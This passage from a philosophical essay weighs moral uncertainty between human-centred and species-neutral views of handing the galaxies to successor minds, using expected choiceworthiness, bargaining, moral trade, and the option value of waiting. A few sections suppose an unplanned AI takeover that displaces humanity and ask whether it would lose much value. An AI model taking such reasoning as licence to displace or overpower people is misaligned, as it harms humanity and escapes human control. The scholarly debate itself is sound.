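In Bostrom's example the AI has already discovered the true morality, so creating the preserve departs from what is right. For someone who gives credence to both views, the preserve is insurance, since it might contain what matters most. Häggström's point about absolute amounts still applies in this case, because creating the preserve doesn't change the galaxies outside it.

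### Fractions and absolute amounts

The scale she uses determines whether the fraction or the absolute amount matters. In the running case, with 20 billion galaxies and even credence in the two views, giving humans one galaxy instead of none adds 1/3 of a point on the human-centred curve. On the species-neutral view, it lowers the value by one 20-billionth of the range.

With equal ranges, k is 1, so the gain is nearly seven billion times the loss. If there were five times as many galaxies, one galaxy would be a fifth as large a share of the total, so the loss would also be a fifth as large. Nash bargaining also works with fractions, because it depends only on the proportion by which each view's gain changes.

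Now suppose the first two galaxies of humans are worth the same on both views, which gave k = 5 × 10¹¹. Giving humans one galaxy then loses 25 points, which is 75 times what it gains. With five times as many galaxies, k would also be five times as large, and the loss would still be 25 points. On this scale, Häggström is right that what happens elsewhere is irrelevant.

His comparison with murder is a good argument against fractional reasoning, and it exposes the same weakness as the earlier objection that equal range ignores the size of the universe. But someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake can give up fractional reasoning and still want the preserve. For someone who gives the two views equal credence, the one-galaxy preserve is better than none if survival plus the lives in the first two galaxies is worth more than 75 times as much as those lives alone.

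That figure assumes that successors use resources a hundred times as well as humans do. With Häggström's 10⁴⁵ beings against 10²⁴, the figure would have to exceed 7 × 10²⁰, which is much harder to believe.

### The best size for a human share

Share gives humans 20 galaxies only because the running case says so. If people can choose any division, they can calculate the best one. For a human share x, the expected choiceworthiness is

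EC(x) = p × x/(x + s) + (1 − p) × k × (1 − x),

where s is 10⁻¹⁰, the share at which humans have half of all the value they could have. Increasing x slightly adds value on the human-centred view at a rate of ps/(x + s)² and loses it on the species-neutral view at a rate of (1 − p)k. The rate of gain falls as x rises, while the rate of loss stays the same. The best share is therefore the one at which they are equal:

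x = √(ps/((1 − p)k)) − s,

or zero if this is negative. (If k is tiny enough for the formula to exceed 1, humans should get everything.) At even credence it gives:

| Stakes ratio (k) | Best human share | Galaxies for humans | Human-centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000035 | 0.0017 | 34 million | almost 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 200,000 | 0.99999 |
| 99 | 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 | 0.9999 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 0.999 |
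| 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 18 | 0.9 |
| 10¹⁰ or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the square root, multiplying k by 10,000 divides the share by only about 100 over most of the table. The human-centred score changes even less, since 2,000 galaxies are nearly as good as 200,000 on this curve. Someone unsure whether k is 1 or 10,000 could choose either share without making a serious mistake on either view.

Some earlier recommendations also become less extreme. The lowest k in the table, which comes from equalising the variance over all possible divisions, favoured Keep over Replace and Share even for someone 99 per cent sure of the species-neutral view. With the same k, if she can choose any division and has equal credence in both views, she would give successors more than 99.8 per cent of the galaxies. Keep won before because a preserve of 20 galaxies was slightly smaller than humans could use, and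 a larger preserve removes that shortfall.

At the other extreme, with k at 5 × 10¹¹, humans get something only if p is above about 98 per cent. At 99 per cent they get four-fifths of a galaxy. Replace was the best of the original three options for that person only because 20 galaxies was more than she thought humans should have.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a larger human share. They consider "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month, for instance, might keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For someone who wants the largest total of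 well-being, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best one. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because a civilisation with digital minds would be enormously rich.

With k at 1, the formula gives humans 0.01 per cent, or two million galaxies in the running case, if one is 99 per cent sure of the human-centred view. But the result depends on how quickly human value levels off. If 0.01 per cent were worth exactly 90 per cent of the maximum, s would be about 10⁻⁵, and humans should get about 0.3 per cent, or 66 million galaxies, at even credence. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore estimate s, but nobody has measured how much of the universe humanity needs.

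Nash bargaining gives almost the same shares as MEC with k at 1. If each view gets its worst score when the talks fail, humans should get about 10⁻⁵ at even credence, 3 × 10⁻⁶ at a p of 0.1 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ at a p of 0.9. If a lottery instead picks one view to decide everything, the share ranges from about 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ over the same credences. The disagreement point mattered far more when there were only three options, because delegates who wanted slightly more than Share offered had to gamble on Keep. Now they can ask for more galaxies without a lottery.

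### When humans can always use more

These small shares are generous only if human-centred value has a ceiling. If every galaxy of humans is worth as much as the last, MEC gives everything to humans when p is greater than (1 − p)k and everything to successors when p is smaller. If each view gets its worst score if bargaining fails, the Nash solution gives humans the fraction p, which is 12 billion galaxies at 60 per cent credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) developed a different bargaining approach to support this kind of split, and they say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in a similar way.

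Most people drawn to the human-centred view will have some credence in several versions of it. Suppose someone has 50 per cent credence in the species-neutral view, 30 per cent in the ceiling view, 10 per cent in the linear human-centred view and 10 per cent in a constraint against ending humanity. If all four have equal amounts at stake, MEC gives humans about 170,000 galaxies, not many fewer than the 200,000 they would get if she had 50 per cent credence in the ceiling view and none in the other human-centred views. The species-neutral view, which is also linear, disagrees with the linear human-centred view about who should have nearly all the galaxies, and MEC follows the species-neutral view because she has more credence in it. If she had more credence in the linear human-centred view, MEC would give humans everything.

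The constraint can protect humanity even when k is too high for the ceiling view to do so. It requires only that humans survive, which they might do around a single star. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, one star is about 5 × 10⁻²² of the total. With k at 5 × 10¹¹ and even credence, leaving that star to humans loses about a ten-billionth of a point, so a very small credence in the constraint is enough to justify it. But one solar system might not satisfy people who care about humanity's future, and on the ceiling view it is barely better than extinction.

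### Trade between groups

So far one person has been dividing the future according to her own doubts, but in practice many people would have a say, and some would be sure which view is right. Ord (2015) describes in *Moral Trade* how people with different moral views can make deals that each side thinks improve the world. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither would do this without the deal, but each thinks the other's contribution does much more good than their own sacrifice takes away.

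Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to space in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people would be satisfied with a flourishing society of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each side would have a future very close to the best it could imagine. This is the same division as Bostrom's, made here as an agreement between people with different views.

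The groups could also trade over which galaxies they get and when they get resources. Some people might care about the galaxies nearest to Earth, while others might not mind where theirs are. Humans could therefore keep the Milky Way and its neighbours with almost no loss to anyone who only wants successors to have good lives somewhere. Similarly, some groups might want resources soon and could trade with groups that can wait.

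Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about deals between people whose views treat value as linear, since neither side can be satisfied with a small share. These people would need what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which serve both views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. In the running case, a hybrid might be minds copied from human brains and then improved. If filling the galaxies with these minds scored 0.8 on both the linear human-centred view and the species-neutral view, both sides would prefer it to an equal split of the galaxies, which gives each 0.5.

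But the most efficient mind on the species-neutral view may have nothing human about it, in which case no hybrid would score well on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that views that look similar can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

The timing of a division also matters, because people with modest wants are easy to satisfy while they are poor, but once they are rich, what they still want may be things of which they can always use more. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists this as one of the main obstacles to trade after superintelligence. Humans living comfortably in 200,000 galaxies might still want more.

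### A treaty is not a compromise in one mind

As Ord notes, moral uncertainty has no default option, so a person can choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if her imaginary delegates fail to agree. Real groups have to accept whatever would happen without an agreement. If humans already control everything, they can keep it by refusing a deal, so successors would have to offer them something besides galaxies, such as better medicine. On the ceiling view, a small offer could be enough, because humans would lose only a hundred-thousandth of a point by giving up all but 200,000 galaxies.

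If extra galaxies mattered less and less to humans, they would have a reason to hide it, since they could ask for far more by claiming that every galaxy mattered equally. A person bargaining between her own views gains nothing by lying about them. Ord calls a related problem counterfactual trust. If Paul offers to become a vegetarian in a trade with Victoria, she has to believe that he wouldn't have done so anyway, and even he may not know. Similarly, people who want successors to flourish might trade with humans for galaxies that humans would never have settled. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, but an enforceable contract doesn't show what someone would have done without it.

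The weights also differ, because a compromise between groups reflects their power, which needn't follow the evidence for their views. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* calculates Nash solutions for groups with equal power and for groups with an 80–20 split. If people with the human-centred ceiling view held 95 per cent of the power, and each side would get its worst outcome without a deal, humans would receive about 870,000 galaxies. This might be a sensible peace agreement, but it would give an undecided person no evidence about which view is right. She might still support it because the people on each side, including those who are mistaken, have claims to fair treatment.

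Successors can't take part in this negotiation if it happens before anyone has built them. Ord points out that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make the deal.

### Threats

Groups can also bargain by threatening to do harm. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

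MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much damage threats could do. Suppose groups spend 1 per cent of all resources carrying out threats. If the worst things are as bad as the best things are good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, but if they are 100 times as bad, the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. They also doubt that laws could easily separate threats from acceptable requests. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her.

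Having only a small share of the resources would limit the harm humans could threaten. With one part in 100,000, they could make the future bad overall on the species-neutral view only if bad things weighed about 100,000 times as much as good ones. Humans would be much more exposed to threats from successors. On a view that gives human happiness and misery equal weight, successors could cancel the value of the human share by using a similar amount, about one part in 100,000 of their own resources, to create miserable humans.

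A person choosing a policy for her own conflicting views can forbid the imaginary delegates who represent them to make threats, but a treaty between humans and their successors would need a real prohibition. Shulman and Bostrom think both sides should agree to measures against the efficient mass production of misery, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off, because preventing such misery matters enormously on many moral views.

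### Whether a human share would last

Successors with 100,000 times as many resources as humans could presumably take the humans' share if they chose to. Giving humans more wouldn't help much, because even at a p of 0.9, MEC with k at 1 and both versions of Nash bargaining leave successors with more than 10,000 times as much as humans. Humans would have to rely on the successors' goodwill or on institutions that the successors could overpower.

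To see how much this matters, suppose that the 20 galaxies in Share last with some probability, that losing them is as bad as Replace, and that Keep is safe.

| Chance that the human share lasts | Share beats Keep if p is below (k = 1) | Share beats Keep if p is below (k = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.991 |

With equal ranges, doubt about the arrangement is a strong reason to choose Keep but a weak reason to choose Replace, because even a poor chance of survival is worth more than the billionth of a point that the species-neutral view loses under Share. With k at 99, the doubt changes little, since the successors' gain outweighs it for nearly everyone.

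These figures may be too favourable to Share. Nobody dies by violence under Replace, but under Share, successors who broke the agreement might kill or enslave people. If that outcome would be worse than Replace by five times the margin by which Keep is better, a 10 per cent chance of it lowers the limit with equal ranges from 0.92 to about 0.59.

The problem gets harder over time because even a small risk of collapse accumulates. If the arrangement had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each century, its chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, would be about one in 22,000. A human share would last that long only if the risk kept falling.

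Shulman and Bostrom think this is the main difficulty, since it is easy to describe a future in which both sides do very well. Some familiar principles would undermine the human share without violence. If digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, their numbers could drive the payment below what a human needs to live. If each had a vote, they could soon outvote humans on taxes and property.

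Limits on reproduction or voting seem fair to digital minds if we would accept the same limits for humans in their position. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. We would probably restrict the machine's use, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child first. If people could copy themselves, we might make them share a single vote with their copies.

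Their main practical suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the human share and will design later generations to want the same. They compare this to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The digital minds' own approval of the arrangement would help.

But we would have designed them to approve, and many people would object to engineering children's genes to make the children loyal to their parents' generation. On a species-neutral view, this objection should count just as much for digital minds. It isn't decisive in the running case, because anyone who designs a mind has to give it some motives, and wanting to leave humans one part in 100,000 of the universe would burden them very little.

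### Survival without control

Some people would think humanity had lost its future even if the preserve lasted forever. They want humans to decide what happens, and a species that survives because others permit it no longer decides. On this view, Share is little better than Replace. Suppose a person gives a third of her credence in the human-centred side to this control view and the rest to the ceiling view. Share then averages about 0.61 on that side instead of 0.91, and if k is 1, she should choose Keep when p is above about 0.72.

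She might be able to divide authority separately from resources. Humans could keep a veto over how the whole civilisation is run, while successors used nearly all the galaxies. Suppose this satisfied the control view completely but lowered the successors' welfare by 5 per cent. At even credence and with k at 1, adding the veto to Share would be worthwhile if she had more than 2.5 per cent of her total credence in the control view. With k at 99, the expected loss from the veto would exceed the expected gain, even if all her credence in human-centred views were in the control view.

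Keeping humans in charge would also mean a tiny minority ruling over possibly wiser minds, which is hard to defend on any view that gives those minds equal standing. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be objectionable and unwise. He thinks beings far more powerful than us probably exist already, for example in distant civilisations, and may have norms we would have reason to respect. Those norms might let each civilisation use part of its resources for its own purposes. That would support a preserve for humans, but someone who wants humans in charge would not regard a preserve as a compromise.

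## Waiting before an irreversible choice

If humans keep control of every galaxy for now, they can still hand them to successors later, but nobody can undo human extinction. (Successors might recreate human beings from stored genomes, but only if they wanted to, and someone who values humanity as an unbroken line might not count the result.) A person who can't tell which view is right therefore has a reason to wait. Waiting keeps each view's preferred option open, and in the meantime she may learn enough to decide between them.

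In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether it is good to prevent human extinction when nobody can be sure that settling space would turn out well. If humanity survives, later generations can still decide against settling space, but extinction would leave nobody to decide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of leaving a decision to people who may know better "option value", and they think preventing extinction has option value on nearly all moral views.

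Waiting differs from choosing Keep, which gives humans the galaxies permanently. A permanent ban on building successors would end the wait, and so would building them. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, values, institutions and the distribution of resources might all become fixed this century in ways that shape civilisation indefinitely.

Creating powerful successors may be irreversible even if humans survive. If people chose Share and later became certain of the human-centred view, the successors would have little reason to give back their nearly 20 billion galaxies. Taking the galaxies by force, if anyone could, might mean killing vast numbers of conscious beings. Choosing Share therefore rules out Keep almost as firmly as choosing Replace does. On the ceiling view, though, Share is a much smaller mistake, only 1/11 of a point worse than Keep.

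### What it is worth to learn more

MacAskill and colleagues use the term "moral information" for anything that should change a person's credence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument or an experience. They calculate its value as the expected choiceworthiness of the person's best choice with the information minus that of her best choice without it.

They illustrate the method with an ice-cream seller who can reserve a beach stall for $10. He will take in $50 in sales if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and the chances are even, so reserving the stall is worth $15 on average. If he knew the weather in advance, he would reserve the stall only for sunny days and his average would rise to $20, so a perfect forecast is worth $5 to him. The forecast would be worth nothing if he were going to reserve the stall either way.

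Now take someone with even credence in the two views, and let k be 1. If Replace and Keep are the only options, choosing now scores 0.5. Suppose that study has a 20 per cent chance of settling which view is right. If it does, she can choose the best option and score 1, and if it doesn't, she is no worse off than before. Waiting therefore scores

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

She also has to allow for a disaster that destroys everything while she waits. If its probability is r and it scores 0, waiting scores (1 − r) × 0.6, which is more than 0.5 as long as r is below one in six. (On the species-neutral view such a disaster is slightly worse than Keep, but if humans use resources 1 per cent as well as successors, this only lowers the limit from 16.7 to 16.5 per cent.)

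If Share is available, she gains much less by waiting to learn more. Choosing Share now scores 21/22, or about 0.955. Waiting helps only if she learns which view is right. If it is the human-centred view, she gains 1/11 of a point by choosing Keep instead of Share. If it is the species-neutral view, she gains a billionth of a point by choosing Replace. Waiting scores about 0.964 before accounting for the risk of disaster, so it is better than choosing Share now only if that risk is below about 1 per cent.

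| What people can choose | Score now | Score after waiting safely | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace or Keep | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Share as well, with an even chance that the human share lasts | 0.73 | 0.78 | 7% |
| Share as well, with a secure human share | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.9% |
| Any division of the galaxies, all secure | 0.99999 | 0.999992 | 0.0002% |

Sharing and waiting are partial substitutes, because both protect the decision-maker against backing the wrong view. The better the compromise available, the less risk she should accept to learn which view is right. But sharing doesn't help if her human-centred view is linear. With even credence and k = 1, every division of the galaxies scores 0.5, so waiting is worth as much as it was when Replace and Keep were the only options.

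Studying a moral question rarely gives anyone certainty, and MacAskill and colleagues show that moral information quickly loses value as it becomes less reliable. They imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. She is 99 per cent sure that better conditions for farmed hens are worth nothing, but has 1 per cent credence in a view on which spending the money on hens would do as much good as 3.8 million years of healthy human life. The expected value of helping the hens is therefore equivalent to 38,000 years of healthy human life, so she should fund the malaria charity. Learning the truth for certain would be worth $3.7 million. If reading the philosophical literature would lead her to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the reading would be worth about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent it would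 be worth about $300,000, and at 70 per cent it would be worth nothing, because she would fund the malaria charity whatever she read.

Someone who can choose Share may well be in that last position. If she starts from even credence and study is 70 per cent reliable, her credence in the human-centred view will move to 70 or 30 per cent, and she should choose Share either way. Only study that is more than about 92 per cent reliable could move her to Keep. If Share isn't available, study that is only 60 per cent reliable raises her score from 0.5 to 0.6, as much as the 20 per cent chance of certainty did.

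### What delay costs

MacAskill and colleagues also describe a student who is unsure how to weigh her family's interests against those of strangers abroad. Using invented numbers, they find that she could justify spending up to sixteen years of a forty-year working life studying ethics if that would give her a certain answer. A civilisation has far more time than a student, but it also loses something by delaying.

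In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of our local supercluster of galaxies. He assumes it contains 10¹³ stars, each of which could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans count, with 10 billion of them around an average star, the loss is more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

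Despite these figures, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants the largest total of well-being should not rush. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what they offer. He calculates that cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which means that each year of delay loses at most about a billionth of the future's value.

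With k at 1, a thousand years of study would therefore lose about a millionth of a point on the species-neutral view, which is trivial beside a gain of 0.1 or even 0.009. The loss matters if people can choose any division of the galaxies, because waiting then gains only two-millionths of a point, and the loss exceeds that after about 4,000 years.

The expected loss from waiting also rises with k. Suppose k is 5 × 10¹¹, the figure we get by giving the first two galaxies of humans the same value on both views. At even credence, each year of delay then loses 250 points. Learning that the human-centred view is right would gain at most one point, so a 20 per cent chance of settling the question is worth at most 0.1 points. That would justify waiting about three and a half hours. Someone with that stakes ratio might still accept a long delay if it made the successors more likely to have good lives,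 because each percentage point of added probability would justify millions of years of delay.

Speed matters more on person-affecting views, which don't count the lives that delay prevents. Advanced technology might halt ageing, and Bostrom thinks it would be unwarranted to put the chance of this happening in our time below, say, 1 per cent. On these views, the risk that people will die of old age before the technology arrives has to be balanced against the risk that a catastrophe will kill them. Roughly 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. If a ten-year delay postponed a cure for ageing by ten years, about 7 per cent of people alive today would die before they could benefit. The delay would be worth it for them as a group only if it reduced the chance of a fatal catastrophe by a similar amount. This is a serious objection to delaying medicine, but a weaker one to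 delaying the decision about who gets the galaxies, since doctors can treat people before that decision is made.

### Whether an impartial view favours slowing AI

Bostrom's argument for safety over speed supports slowing down AI only if an AI takeover would destroy most of the future's value. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxies empty, but AI that displaced humanity could settle them, and its civilisation might be full of worthwhile lives. The deaths of the people alive at the time would still be a disaster, but most of the future's value might not be lost. So someone who thinks a tiny reduction in the risk of takeover justifies a long delay may be assuming that the human species has special value, which an impartial utilitarian doesn't accept.

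Defenders of delay can reply that AIs may not be conscious, whereas we know that people are. Even conscious AIs might care about nothing we would recognise as valuable, and so fill the galaxies with things of very little value. Human generations share genes and culture, so our descendants will likely care about much of what we care about. But AI developers train their systems on human writing, so AIs may inherit some of our culture too, and nobody has good evidence about whether their aims would be better or worse than ours by impartial standards. Other defenders simply want humanity to continue, and don't think they need to justify that preference.

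If an AI civilisation that arose by accident could be anything from worthless to excellent, its average value is lower than that of successors that people designed to live well. An impartial person therefore has some reason to delay, though a much weaker one than for stopping an asteroid.

In the running case, suppose an unplanned takeover scores 0 on the human-centred view and v on the species-neutral view. If only Replace and Keep are available, waiting is better than choosing now when the risk of takeover is below 0.1/(0.6 − 0.5v).

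The limit is one in six when v is 0, as before, and about 29 per cent when v is 0.5. When v is 1 there is no limit, because a takeover would be no worse than Replace, which she might have chosen anyway. This leaves out any killing, which would matter a great deal on most views. If Share is available, the limit is only about 2 per cent even when v is 1, because a takeover would lose her the human galaxies she could have secured at once.

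For someone who gives credence to both views, a preference for the human species is one of the two views she is weighing, not a hidden premise. It should count in proportion to her credence in it. She makes a mistake only if she also treats it as part of the species-neutral view.

### Whether later deciders would choose better

Waiting helps only if the people who eventually decide are better placed to do so than we are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they would need better values, a better understanding of what would happen, or a greater willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. To call off the settlement of space, they would probably have to pass a high threshold in all of these, so a little progress would achieve nothing. They would also need enough coordination to stop a single group from going ahead alone. Waiting to create successors requires the same coordination, since one group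 that went ahead could end the wait for everyone.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that option value is missing where people would need it most. Indifferent or malicious agents would probably control the worst futures, and they wouldn't use the option well. In their model, where the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, option value came to only 0.07. Rozendal takes the same view in a thesis section that he also shared separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*.

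Their doubts are about preventing extinction and apply only partly to Replace. A person deciding about Replace can ask how likely people are to act on what they learn. Suppose people would agree to end humanity only half the time if study showed the species-neutral view to be right. With Replace and Keep as the only options, waiting then scores 0.55 instead of 0.6, and the highest risk worth taking falls from one in six to one in eleven. If people would never agree, waiting gains nothing, because humans will keep everything whatever they find out.

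When Share is available, people who wait may never choose it. They may get used to owning everything, or come to think of the galaxies as rightfully theirs. If there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that waiting will turn into Keep permanently, someone who gives the two views equal credence should choose Share now, even if waiting carries no other risk.

Humans are also poor judges of whether humans should be replaced, because self-serving, conformist and status quo biases all favour keeping humanity in charge. MacAskill and colleagues grant that people often change their moral views too readily when they meet a new argument, but add that these biases make people more resistant to changing their minds than they should be.

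She can correct for a bias if she can roughly estimate its size. Suppose a panel of humans always endorses the human-centred view if it is right, but endorses the species-neutral view only half the time if that is right. If she starts with equal credence in the two views, a verdict for the human-centred view should raise her credence in it only to two-thirds, and Share would still be best. A verdict for the species-neutral view should make her certain of it, because the panel never reaches that verdict by mistake. A panel of people who have spent their careers building artificial minds might need the opposite correction.

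### Temporary commitments

People can try to make their early decisions expire. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends that any major new institution for governing superintelligence be explicitly temporary, with a clause that requires people to reauthorise it after a set period. His model is Intelsat, the American-led international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members set it up under interim agreements and revisited the terms after five years.

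An expiry date suits a ban on creating successors, since people can lift the ban when it lapses. It is much less useful for Share. A treaty that gave successors 20 billion galaxies for a century might expire, but humans would have no means of making the successors leave. Temporary commitments therefore protect the option of Replace better than the option of Keep.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, also proposes a pause tied to an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast technological progress driven by advanced AI. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold based on technical benchmarks, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and call an international convention. The threshold should come early enough to precede the worst risks, but late enough for advanced AI to help people deliberate.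 A month might be long enough to agree that nobody should settle by acting alone whether humanity's survival is what makes the future good, though it is too short to answer that question.

One argument against always waiting is that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such deals to insurance against lightning, which nobody can buy once the house has been struck. If supporters of the human-centred and species-neutral views each have an even chance of controlling the galaxies, both sides expect a score of 0.5 without a deal. If they agree now that whoever wins will follow Share, the human-centred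 side expects about 0.91 and the species-neutral side almost 1. Once it is clear who has won, the winners have no reason of their own to sign.

People who make such deals early may misunderstand what they are giving away. Forethought suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms, limiting how much they can stake, and providing ways to cancel a deal that rested on a misconception. A limit would favour the human-centred side. If neither side could promise away more than 1 per cent of the galaxies, the human-centred side's expected score would rise slightly, to about 0.955, because it would keep nearly everything if it won and would still get its 20 galaxies if it lost. The species-neutral side's expected score would fall to about 0.505, because it would get only 1 per cent of the galaxies if humans ended up in control.
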